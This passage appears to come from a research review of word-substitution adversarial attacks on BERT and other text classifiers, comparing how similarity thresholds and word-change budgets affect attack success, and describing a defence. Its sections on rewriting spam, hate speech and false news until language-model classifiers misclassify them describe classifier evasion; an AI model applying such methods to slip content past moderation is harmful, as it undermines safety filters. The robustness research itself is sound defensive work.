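| 0.8 | 0.90, original text | 7.51% | 87% | 11.09% | 87% |

The largest change in the table came when Hauser and colleagues kept TextFooler's usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.878 (0.88 in the table) and only switched the comparison to the original text. BERT's accuracy after attack rose from 14% to 71% on AG News and from 9% to 49% on Yelp. Much of TextFooler's reported success therefore depended on small steps adding up to a large change, which the threshold stated in the TextFooler paper appears to rule out.

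The smaller effect on Yelp makes sense if attacks there need fewer changes. When Hauser and colleagues ran standard TextFooler on the training texts, it replaced an average of 16% of the words on Yelp and 24% on AG News. About 26% of its Yelp outputs differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. A text with only one or two replacements has little opportunity to drift from the original, so comparing the two stops fewer attacks.

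Raising either threshold further continues to lower the attack success rate. With the word-level threshold at 0.7, raising the sentence-level threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the success rate by almost half on AG News and by about 40% on Yelp. With the sentence-level threshold at 0.90, raising the word-level threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut it by about a third on AG News and by more than half on Yelp.

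Based on their own human ratings, Hauser and colleagues consider even these thresholds fairly lenient, and they conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. The accuracy figures support that conclusion for these attacks. But Hauser and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the roughly 70 of 1,000 news items that still fooled BERT under the strictest limits, so it isn't clear how many of those are real failures.

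### TFAdjusted and its ablation

Morris and colleagues had already tested stricter limits in 2020 with TFAdjusted, which has thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences as well as a grammar checker. They also ran an ablation, which means removing one part at a time to see how much it contributes. These are the attack success rates against BERT:

| Limits | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
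| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| TFAdjusted without grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| TFAdjusted without sentence-level threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| TFAdjusted without word-level threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The stricter limits lowered the attack's success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. If the classifiers had about the same clean accuracy as those in the TextFooler paper, BERT's accuracy under TFAdjusted would be about 77% on MR, 78% on IMDB, 92% on Yelp, 83% on SNLI and 73% on MNLI.

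The size of the drop is a little uncertain, but the discrepancies are too small to matter when the drop is more than 70 points. In a separate comparison on MR, Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's success rate as 91.1%, not 86.6%. The accuracies in the TextFooler paper imply exactly 86.6%, so they may have taken that figure from the paper instead of measuring it on their own classifier. The MNLI rate for TFAdjusted is also slightly different in the ablation, at 14.3%.

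The word-level threshold was the most important limit in this attack. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than TextFooler's, even though the 0.98 sentence-level threshold still applied. The 15-word window may explain this. An average IMDB review has room for about fourteen separate windows, so an attack can make one bad replacement in each without any two appearing in the same comparison. An MR sentence has about 20 words, which leaves room for only one or two, and the success rate on MR without the word-level threshold was much lower, at 52.9%.

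This seems to conflict with the results from Hauser and colleagues, where adding a sentence-level threshold of 0.88 stopped most attacks on AG News even though the word-level threshold was only 0.5. But the two experiments used different encoders, and a threshold of 0.98 with the BERT encoder may well be less strict than one of 0.88 with USE. Neither experiment shows whether word-level or sentence-level thresholds are stricter in general.

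### Why one limit's effect depends on the others

A replacement has to pass every limit, so the effect of removing one limit depends on how many candidates would still fail the others. Suppose an attack has 50 candidates for a word, of which five pass the word-level threshold, 20 pass the sentence-level threshold, and two pass both. Removing the sentence-level threshold gives the attack three more choices, removing the word-level threshold gives it 18 more, and removing both gives it 48 more.

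The MR results for TFAdjusted suggest the same overlap among whole texts. With all its limits, TFAdjusted fooled BERT on 10.6% of the texts that it attacked. The rate was 28.7% without the sentence-level threshold and 52.9% without the word-level threshold. Both of these groups should include the original 10.6%, so together they cover at most

28.7% + 52.9% − 10.6% = 71.0%

of the texts. TextFooler, where both limits are looser, fooled BERT on 86.6% or 91.1%. For at least 15% to 20% of the texts, then, the attack seems to succeed only if both limits loosen, and either strict limit is enough to stop it. This is a rough estimate, since a greedy search can miss a solution that it found under stricter limits, and TFAdjusted's grammar checker stayed on during both removals.

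In the ablation, removing the grammar checker never raised the success rate by more than two points. But the other two limits were at their strictest, and few of the remaining candidates introduced an error that the checker could find. The checker would reject more candidates in a looser attack such as TextFooler, where about half of the outputs contain new errors that it can find.

### Comparing attacks under equal limits

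Papers that introduce an attack usually compare its success rate with those of earlier attacks. If the new attack also has looser limits, readers can't tell from the comparison whether its search is better. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler fooled an older entailment model on 95.8% of SNLI texts, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack of 2018. But the genetic attack had a stricter word-level limit and considered only a few neighbours per word.

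Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR with identical limits:

| Limits | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's reported advantage must have come from its looser limits. Switching to the genetic search added 1.4 to 3.9 points, while loosening the limits added more than 80. TextFooler's search is still more practical because it needed 42 times fewer queries with loose limits and over 160 times fewer with strict ones.

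Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Searching for a Search Method*. They ran ten search procedures against BERT in three settings. The first took counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.9 and required a BERTScore of at least 0.9. The second took WordNet synonyms and required a USE similarity of at least 0.9 on the angular scale, which is a cosine of 0.951. The third took candidates from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, and required only the BERTScore. All three required the substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the ten searches.

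| Dataset | Counter-fitted neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 29.9–47.2% | 53.7–74.9% | 72.3–96.6% |
| MR | 17.0–21.8% | 53.4–65.8% | 48.8–82.4% |
| SNLI | 18.3–20.1% | 46.2–52.6% | 68.4–89.4% |

On SNLI, replacing the worst search method with the best raised the attack's success rate by two points when the candidates were counter-fitted neighbours. Taking candidates from HowNet instead raised the success rate of even the worst search by 50 points. The choice of search mattered more where the limits left more candidates. With HowNet on MR, for example, the best search beat the worst by 34 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because the source of candidates changes too, but they show that a success rate means little without a description of the candidates available to the attack.

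Yoo and colleagues also single out a 2019 attack that its developers had presented as better than the genetic attack. The 2019 attack used no limits to preserve meaning.

Hauser and colleagues applied a minimum word-level cosine similarity of 0.5 to four published attacks. TextFooler already had this limit, so its results stayed the same.

| Attack | AG News: own limits | AG News: with 0.5 added | Yelp: own limits | Yelp: with 0.5 added |
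|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 84.99% | 90.47% | 90.47% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

BERT-Attack and PWWS both did slightly better than TextFooler on Yelp with their own limits, but fell far behind it with the added limit. BAE failed almost completely, because very few words are likely in context according to BERT, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word, and keep the USE score above 0.936.

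This comparison favours TextFooler, though. TextFooler takes its candidates from the counter-fitted vectors, so most of them are close to the original word by the measure that the added limit uses. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, and some of these have a low cosine similarity to the original word even when they fit the sentence. The limit may therefore have lowered PWWS's success rate partly by removing good replacements. Even so, a threshold far below the 0.9 in TFAdjusted is enough to change which attack looks strongest.

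A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by fixing the limits in advance. In their 2021 benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues set a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, and maximums for the number of synonyms per word, the share of changed words and the number of queries. Defences tested this way face attacks under the same limits, even if people disagree about whether those limits are right.

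### Whether strict limits hide real failures

A low success rate under strict limits may mean that the classifier resisted many good replacements, or that the attack had almost none to try. Berger and colleagues argue that this shortage is a serious problem at a word-level threshold of 0.9, where most words in the counter-fitted vocabulary have no permitted replacement.

They ran several attacks on BERT, with and without the limits that Yoo and colleagues had set for counter-fitted neighbours. With TextFooler's search, the limits reduced the success rate from 99.8% to 17.0% on MR and from 100% to 18.7% on SNLI. Another attack, which goes through the words in random order and always takes the nearest neighbour, fooled BERT on 55.5% of MR texts without the limits and 11.1% with them. A word's nearest neighbour is usually the same in both cases, so the limits must have worked largely by restricting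 which words the attack could replace.

The query counts for TFAdjusted support this. With TextFooler's search, it used an average of 27 queries on MR. MR sentences average 20 words, and ranking the words takes about one query each. That leaves around seven queries for trying replacements, which is too few for a demanding test of the classifier.

Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen MR texts with the results of both attacks. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Most of TextFooler's eight extra successes relied on substitutions that should be rejected, such as "pompous" for "powerful". But in one review it changed only "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT went from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. Many readers would accept that replacement, but the stricter limits ruled it out. TFAdjusted succeeded only on the text where BERT's confidence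 in its original answer was lowest, at 60.8%. A single case proves little, but an attack with few options should succeed more easily when the classifier is near its decision boundary.

Berger and colleagues also conclude that the classifiers are very brittle. Words with any permitted neighbours have fewer than three on average, and choosing one at random is often enough to change the prediction. By this reasoning, a success rate of 17% to 20% is high for an attack with so few permitted substitutions.

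The main reply is that looser limits admit far more bad replacements than good ones. Hauser and colleagues say they would learn more from a 10% to 20% success rate made up of valid examples than from an 80% to 90% rate that relies on nonsensical words. Part of the objection is also weakened by their use of word-level thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, which leave far more candidates than 0.9. BERT still kept 71% to 84% accuracy on AG News once the sentence-level check used the original text.

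An attack with looser similarity limits may not find more valid examples. Looser limits allow more candidate texts, but the attack stops at the first one that fools the classifier, which may well be invalid. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of standard TextFooler's successes are valid. On AG News, where its success rate was 84.99%, that would be 3.4% of the attacked texts. Under their strictest limits the success rate was 7.51%, so if half of those successes were valid, the strict attack would have found slightly more valid examples. Nobody has checked whether half of them are valid, and the 4% is a rough estimate.

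The drop in attack success is strong evidence that most of the 2019 results depended on loose limits. It is much weaker evidence that BERT can handle every good synonym, because the strictest attacks tested so few. Morris and colleagues claim only that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when the replacements must preserve meaning and grammar, and they add that their limits won't suit every use. It would help if papers also reported how many texts had any permitted replacement. If only 40% do and the attack fools the classifier on a quarter of those, the success rate is 10%. The attack fails on the other 90% of texts, but 60% had no permitted replacement, so the classifier withstood actual substitutions on only 30%.

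### Thresholds in newer attacks

Later work has tried similarity thresholds on attacks in which a language model rewrites a whole text. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news until another language model misclassified them. After each attempt, a model scored how similar the new text was to the original, and the attack could revise the text for up to eight rounds. With GPT-4o in every role, the stronger of their two attacks succeeded on 47% to 97% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

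They report that the attack holds up across different similarity thresholds, unlike the word-substitution attacks on BERT. One possible reason is that rewriting a text allows far more ways to express the same thing than swapping single words, so some remain even under a stricter limit. But the scores may also be too coarse for the threshold to matter. Llama-3-70B, one of the two scoring models, gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, and never used 3, 4 or 5. Every threshold from 3 to 6 therefore accepts the same texts.

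The similarity scores were also sometimes wrong. Sultana and colleagues looked through the outputs of the simpler attack on Llama-3-70B and found that many had received high scores despite being much shorter than the originals and keeping only fragments of their content. A constant success rate across thresholds is therefore reassuring only if the score can detect a loss of meaning.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attacks on a language model that answers a question about a given document. The attacks reword the question until the answer no longer agrees with the document. Those that replace individual words use a cosine similarity threshold during the search, because asking a language model to compare meanings thousands of times would take too much computation. A language model checks whether the old and new questions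 entail each other only after the search ends.

A reworded question must pass this final check to count as a success, so a high cosine similarity isn't enough. The check isn't perfect, though. In one printed example, the attack changed "the total number of shares of common stock" to "the total number per share of common stock". The target model had answered the original question correctly, but it replied that it was unable to answer the reworded one.

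## Whether similarity matters more than the number of words changed

No published experiment appears to have varied both the similarity required of replacement words and the number of words an attack may change, so the evidence on which matters more is indirect. It suggests that similarity matters more for preserving the text's meaning. Both limits have large effects on whether the attack fools the classifier, but the choice of which words to replace may matter more than either.

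### Count budgets and the robustness radius

A count budget is the largest number of words that an attack may change, and papers usually state it as a share of the text. In their 2021 benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues allowed 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB. The texts average 44 and 208 words respectively, so an attack could change about 13 words in a news item and 21 in a film review, which makes the IMDB budget larger despite its lower percentage. They introduced the limit because most attacks had none and some changed every word in a sentence, which they considered too much for any defence to resist.

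PivotAttack, from 2026, controls both similarity and the number of words changed. For each word, it picks the candidate that keeps the whole text most similar to the original, and it skips versions that change too large a share of the words. Liang and colleagues let this limit vary with the number of queries left.

In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the number of words changed to measure the classifier instead of the attack. Each word in a text X has a fixed list of permitted replacements, and Ω_r(X) is the set of texts that differ from X in at most r words, using only those lists. The classifier is robust at radius r if it labels every text in Ω_r(X) correctly. Its maximum robustness radius, R, is the largest such r.

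An attack can only give an upper bound on R. If it finds an adversarial example with k changed words, R is at most k − 1. Replacing one word in "Perfect performance by the actor" fooled BERT, so R is 0 for that sentence. Proving that R is at least r requires showing that no text in Ω_r(X) fools the classifier, and the simplest way to do that is to test every text in the set.

R also depends on the lists of candidate substitutes. Adding candidates can lower R but never raise it, so a radius of three shows much less robustness with five close synonyms per word than with 50 loose neighbours.

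### How many texts each limit allows

If a text has n replaceable words and each has v candidates, the number of versions with exactly r changes is

C(n, r) × v^r

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of n. For a text of 40 words:

| Words changed | Candidates per word | Ways to choose positions | Ways to fill them | Possible texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 91,390 | 6,250,000 | about 5.7 × 10¹¹ |
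| 4 | 3 | 91,390 | 81 | about 7.4 million |
| 2 | 50 | 780 | 2,500 | about 2 million |

Cutting the candidates for each word from 50 to 3 makes the set of possible texts about 77,000 times smaller, and cutting the number of changed words from four to two makes it about 293,000 times smaller. Either way, a few million texts remain, so the size of the set alone doesn't show which limit matters more.

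A strict similarity threshold also reduces the number of positions where a word can be replaced. At a minimum cosine of 0.9, only about 27% of the counter-fitted vocabulary has any neighbour. If the same share held in running text, about 11 of the 40 words would be replaceable, and changing four of them, with three candidates each, would leave 330 × 81 = 26,730 possible texts. The threshold would then partly limit the number of words changed, because an attack can change only the replaceable ones.

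The size of the set matters more for a proof, which has to cover every text in it, than for an attack. TextFooler's greedy search would submit at most 40 × 50 = 2,000 altered versions of this text. The set's contents also matter, because a word's three nearest neighbours are more likely to preserve its meaning than the next 47, and a limit of two changed words still allows all 50.

### What happens as the budget grows

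Yang and colleagues give the cleanest evidence on the count. They took each word's candidates from HowNet and kept the five most similar by word vector. For 200 texts per dataset, they then tested every permitted combination, stopping early only if one fooled the classifier. These are the shares of texts on which at least one version fooled BERT:

| Most words changed | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
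| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 67.5% | – | 93.6% |

An exhaustive test can't miss an adversarial example, and the candidate lists stay the same from row to row, so the increase comes only from the number of words changed. On MR, the share of texts that the attack could break more than tripled when the limit rose from one word to four. The IMDB column stops at three words because proving a single review safe at that limit already took nearly two hours on average.

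Proofs of robustness took less time than successful searches for adversarial examples, even though a proof has to test every permitted version of a text and a search stops at the first adversarial example it finds. On MR with four changes, the average proof took 46 seconds and the average successful search took 257. On SNLI the times were 0.04 and 3.17 seconds. Many of the texts proved robust probably had few permitted replacements, and so far fewer versions to test, which would explain part of BERT's apparent robustness.

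Yang and colleagues used a faster, non-exhaustive search to fool BERT on 89.9% of IMDB reviews, changing only 4.52 words on average. Their method keeps several promising versions of the text at once and looks ahead to choose which word to replace next. Given the same candidate substitutes, TextFooler's search succeeded on 71.4% of reviews and changed about three times as large a share of the words. The reported number of changed words is therefore an upper limit on the number needed, and a better search can lower it without any change in semantic similarity.

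Random replacements give a very different picture. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random versions of each text, with up to a quarter of the words replaced, and measured the share that BERT still classified correctly. The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees an error below ε with probability above 1 − δ if

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 2.5 percentage points and δ = 0.005, this requires 4,794 versions. On 90.66% of IMDB reviews, BERT was right on more than 90% of the random versions. There are many more ways to change 50 words than five, so a random version of an average review would typically have about 50 words replaced, close to the full quarter. BERT usually still classified the review correctly after that many random replacements, but it failed after four or five deliberately chosen ones.

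An attacker who picks words at random can still fool BERT by trying many versions. If 5% of the versions fool it, an attacker who tries 50 has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% chance of finding one that works. This helps explain how hard-label attacks can start from random synonyms and still fool BERT on nearly every Yelp review.

### More words or more candidates

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, came closest to comparing the count with another limit. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that classified texts on request. The attack can't see the model's scores, so it asks the model how confident it is and looks for replacements that lower the stated confidence. They varied the number of words that the attack could change and the number of counter-fitted neighbours per word, one at a time. On AG News, the success rates were:

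| Limit that varies | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed, with 10 candidates each | 9.0% | 17.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | – |
| Candidates per word, with up to 5 words changed | 10.1% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 24.6% | 30.9% |

The attack worked about as well when it could change up to 20 words with 10 candidates for each as when it could change up to 5 words with 50 candidates for each. The two settings used almost the same number of queries, 134 and 132 per text, and their successful outputs had the same average similarity to the originals, 0.91. On these news items, allowing more word changes and allowing more candidates per word look like two ways of giving the attack more attempts.

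Results differ for short texts because they have few words to replace. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the attack's success rate leveled off at about 50% after five words were changed. Extending the list of candidate replacements from 1 to 50 raised the success rate from 12.7% to 61.9%.

Only large differences in these results mean much, because each AG News figure comes from about 70 attacked texts. In a larger run with apparently the same settings, the attack succeeded on 30.7% of the texts, compared with 17.4% in the smaller run.

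Li and colleagues had done a similar test on BERT in 2021 with five attacks. Accuracy fell as the candidate lists grew, but hardly at all beyond 50 candidates, so they set the limit at 50. They chose the 30% and 10% word budgets the same way.

The length of the candidate list roughly limits how dissimilar a substitute can be, because attacks add neighbours in order of similarity, so the 50th is less similar to the original word than the fifth. But both groups kept the sentence-level similarity threshold at 0.84, so neither tested how the effect of limiting the number of words changed varies with that threshold.

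### Which words change

Position can matter even when the count doesn't change. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with its usual ranking of words, then with randomly chosen words, keeping the share of changed words the same:

| Dataset | Words changed | Accuracy left, ranked words | Accuracy left, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG News | 22.0% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
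| SNLI | 18.5% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Random choice cut the attack's success rate on AG News from 87% to 14%. The candidates came from the same source and had to pass the same checks, so neither the limit on the number of words changed nor the limits on similarity can explain the difference.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect somewhat. The 22% is an average, so the ranked attack could change more words in a difficult text. If the random version had to stop at 22% in every text, that limit alone prevented some successes. An attack can also make up for choosing poor positions by changing more words. Berger and colleagues fooled BERT on 55.5% of MR texts by going through the words in random order, with no similarity limits.

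Ranking helped much less in the tests by Formento and colleagues. Across two language models and three datasets, with a budget of five words, it changed the success rate by between a loss of about 1 point and a gain of 11. The models output their confidence as one of only five levels, from "lowest" to "highest", which may be too coarse to show which words matter. Five words may also be most of the words available in a short question, so their order would make little difference.

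### Why the published averages can't separate count from closeness

Across the 15 classification averages that Jin and colleagues report, sentence similarity drops by about 0.018 for each extra percentage point of words changed, and a straight line fits closely (R² of 0.94). They saw this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed, but it also means that readers can't tell from the averages which one made the attack work.

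Much of the correlation comes from how USE scores similarity. In Chiang and Lee's tests, similarity fell as more words changed, and by almost the same amount for antonyms as for synonyms. USE therefore measures the number of changed words more reliably than the quality of the replacements.

A sentence-level threshold that compares with the original text therefore partly limits the number of words changed. Hauser and colleagues found that comparing with the original text stopped most of TextFooler's attacks on AG News, but the check may have worked mainly by stopping the attack after a few words, so the result may not be strong evidence for the importance of similarity. The word-level threshold measures closeness better because it scores each replacement separately.

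Changing fewer words can either raise or lower an altered text's similarity to the original. *HQA-Attack* (2024) describes a hard-label attack that puts some original words back into the altered text, and each restored word both lowers the number of changes and raises the similarity. In *SSCAE* (2024), where a language model supplies the candidate substitutes, longer candidate lists raised the success rate and reduced the share of changed words, but the altered texts were less consistent in meaning with the originals. Beyond 50 candidates, the success rate hardly improved while the loss of meaning grew faster. An attack with looser similarity limits can succeed with fewer substitutions because each one can change the meaning more.

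Another problem is that the perturbed-word percentage usually covers only successful attacks. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits on MR, the percentage fell from 18.9% to 11.1%, but the attack also succeeded far less often. The second average therefore covers a much smaller group of texts, probably the easiest ones to attack, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that strict limits make an attack change fewer words.

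The average number of words changed can be misleading when it covers only the texts an attack fooled. Suppose a loose attack fools ten texts, changing one word in two of them, two words in another two, and so on up to five, for an average of three. A strict attack fools only the two texts that had needed one change, and it changes two words in each. The average falls from three to two, even though the strict attack changed more words than the loose one in both texts it fooled.

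### How bad replacements add up

The count matters for meaning because every replacement is another chance to spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues turned this into an estimate of how many successful attacks are valid. They call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If each replacement has a probability p of being valid, independently of the others, then the probability that all i replacements are valid is pⁱ. Averaging over the number of replacements gives

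P(valid) = Σ P(i) × pⁱ

where P(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words.

Raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements when they saw them in context. At that rate, an attack with one replacement would be valid 24% of the time, one with two replacements 5.8%, and one with three 1.4%. Chiang and Lee report that TextFooler changes about 9 of the 38.6 words in an average AG News item. For nine replacements, the same calculation gives about three valid texts in a million.

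Nearly all the valid examples must therefore come from attacks that change one or two words. Only 11% of TextFooler's outputs on AG News and 26% on Yelp changed so few. Even if all of these changed just one word, and all the others changed three, the valid share would be

AG News: 0.11 × 0.24 + 0.89 × 0.24³ = 3.9%

Yelp: 0.26 × 0.24 + 0.74 × 0.24³ = 7.3%

These are upper limits, consistent with Hauser and colleagues' estimate of about 4% for TextFooler. Their estimates are slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE, so they conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

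The same formula can compare count with closeness, since closer replacements should raise p and a smaller budget lowers i:

| Share of replacements that are valid (p) | 1 change | 2 changes | 4 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 24% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 39% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% |

Halving the number of changed words has the same effect as raising p to its square root. Going from four changes to two, for example, is equivalent to raising p from 24% to 49%. However, no limit on the number of changes can raise the valid share above p. With TextFooler's replacements, even an attack limited to one word would be invalid three times out of four, while an attack with excellent replacements could change nine words and usually preserve the meaning. This is the best argument that similarity matters more than the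 number of changes, at least for whether an attack is a fair test.

### How far to trust the estimate

The argument assumes that replacements are independent, but Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that replacements in the same text affect one another. They expect their estimate to make the attacks look better than they are, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone. They also note that most of the attacks choose the last replacement for its similarity to the original, so that replacement tends to be milder than the rest.

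That milder last replacement could equally make the estimate too harsh. When an attack changes only one word, that replacement is also the last, so the attack should be more likely than average to be valid. One-word attacks make up most of the valid examples in the calculation.

Differences between texts also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose half the texts contain words with good synonyms, so that 48% of their replacements are valid, and the other half contain none. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of attacks with two changes are valid (half of 0.48²), twice what the formula gives.

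Requiring every replacement to be valid is also strict, because readers may accept a text despite one odd word. Herel and colleagues asked annotators a lenient question about whole texts, and the annotators accepted 43% of TextFooler's altered film-review sentences. TextFooler changes about three words in such a sentence, and the formula predicts that only 1.4% of sentences with that many changes would be valid. The 96% to 99% is therefore best read as an estimate under a strict definition of validity.

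Dyrmishi and colleagues studied nine attacks and found that people rated texts with a larger share of changed words as more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. But the share had no measurable effect on whether people gave the text its correct label. Letting an attack change more words may therefore harm the meaning without making the classifier's new answer right. These are correlations across different attacks, though, and an attack that changes more words may also choose worse replacements.

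### What a direct test would need

A direct test would run one attack on the same texts at several word-level similarity thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and combine each with limits of one, two, four and eight changed words. The candidate lists would need to be the same length at every threshold, because a stricter threshold would otherwise also give the attack fewer substitutes to try. For short texts and small limits, the test could use exhaustive search, as Yang and colleagues did, so that a weak search couldn't distort the result. Some studies already fix the number of changes. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), for instance, allows exactly one replacement and measures how often a given word can change a classifier's prediction. Varying the similarity threshold in that setting would show the effect of similarity while the number of changed words stayed the same.

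People would also have to judge the outputs, because there is no natural way to compare raising the minimum cosine similarity by 0.1 with allowing one fewer word to be changed. A fair comparison would measure how many invalid examples each limit removes for each valid example it loses. The success rate alone isn't enough, because an attack that finds no examples also produces no invalid ones.

Current evidence suggests that similarity matters more, because requiring close substitutes reduces attack success even without a limit on the number of words changed. With no such limit, raising the word-level similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut TextFooler's success rate against ALBERT from 86.3% to 15.1%. In the tests of TFAdjusted, removing the word-level threshold restored most of the attack's success. Changing many words at random rarely fooled BERT when the candidate substitutes were close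 to the originals.

The number of words changed may affect attack success as much as similarity does. With the same candidate substitutions, reducing the budget from four words to one cut the share of MR texts that could fool BERT from 67.5% to 20.0%. This relative fall of 70% is smaller than the 82% for the ALBERT thresholds, but the two tests differ too much in model, data and search for the gap to show that similarity matters more. Part of the threshold's effect may also come from limiting the number of words changed, since a strict threshold leaves fewer words to replace.

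The case for similarity mattering more is stronger when judging whether an attack preserves meaning, because changing fewer words doesn't make a bad replacement any better. Existing results don't show which limit has more effect on how often the classifier fails. Anyone choosing settings for an attack would do best to set a standard for replacement quality first, then report the success rate at several limits on the number of words changed.

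## What the replacements exploit and what training on them changes

Most attacks on BERT succeed by substituting words that rarely occur in its fine-tuning data. Training on similar replacements makes a classifier harder to fool, but the size of the gain depends heavily on whether the defence used the attacker's word list and whether anyone attacked the classifier after training.

### Rare words and words from other classes

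Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occur in the training data. They also checked whether each word is relatively more frequent in the text's correct class than in any other. These are their results for AG News:

| Attack | Median occurrences: original word | Median occurrences: replacement | Most frequent in correct class: original word | Most frequent in correct class: replacement |
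|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 67% | 25% |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 60% | 16% |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 66% | 23% |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 53% | 9% |

On Yelp, the median for TextFooler fell from 4,240 to 19.

Hauser and colleagues point out that many replacements are more typical of a wrong class, and that it would be unsurprising if such swaps fooled a classifier that only counted words. But AG News has four classes, so a word unrelated to any topic would be most frequent in the correct class about a quarter of the time, and TextFooler's replacements match that rate. TextFooler seems to work mainly by swapping words typical of the correct class for words not typical of any particular class. PWWS and BAE more often add words typical of a wrong class. However, when a word occurs only a few times, the class it appears in most often is partly due to chance.

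BERT-Attack succeeds with fairly common words. Hauser and colleagues suspect this is because its weak similarity limits let it use whichever words damage the prediction most. The other attacks are limited to words closer in meaning to the originals, and may depend on those the classifier has had little or no training on.

### Unfamiliar words or misunderstood synonyms

A rare replacement could fool BERT because BERT never learned that it means the same as the original word, or because fine-tuning never connected it with a label. If the training reviews contain "expressive" hundreds of times but never "affective", BERT has had no chance to learn whether "affective" counts as praise, even if it learned the word's meaning in pre-training.

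Hauser and colleagues favour the explanation that the replacements work by making the input unfamiliar to the model, and describe the altered texts as outside the distribution of the training data. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, go further and treat such texts as unlike the pre-training data too, though they take this view from earlier work.

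Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary words sometimes also change a model's prediction. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a classifier switched its label to positive for a review that began "I've finally found a movie worse than" when "discovered" replaced "found". Rare replacements also tend to be poor ones. "Lanza" for "launch" is both unfamiliar and wrong, so word counts alone can't separate the effect of rarity from that of a changed meaning. Comparing rare and common replacements that people had judged equally good would isolate the effect of rarity.

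### Training on random neighbours

If unfamiliar words are the problem, showing the classifier more of them should help. Hauser and colleagues' defence does this in training and then adds a second step when the classifier is in use. The training works as follows:

1. For each batch of training texts, use gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most to the prediction, leaving out stop words.
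2. Replace each of these with a random neighbour whose cosine similarity in the counter-fitted space is above 0.5, the same threshold as TextFooler's. The chance of drawing a neighbour is proportional to one minus its cosine, so a neighbour at 0.5 is five times as likely as one at 0.9. This imitates the attacks, which tend to pick distant words.
3. Train on the altered texts and the originals together, with the same labels.

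To classify a new text, the defence makes eight copies, each with a random 40% of the words replaced by random neighbours. It adds up the classifier's raw scores for the copies and predicts the class with the highest total. These are the results against TextFooler:

| Defence | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: attack success | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 84.99% | 97.31% | 90.47% |
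| Training step only | 94.82% | 52.37% | 97.10% | 29.79% |
| Training step and eight copies | 93.84% | 3.93% | 96.59% | 4.37% |
| Eight copies only | 87.89% | 10.32% | 94.50% | 6.07% |

The training step barely reduces clean accuracy. It also helps when the attack has tighter limits. When the sentence-level check compared the altered text with the original, training lowered TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 24.95% to 16.11%.

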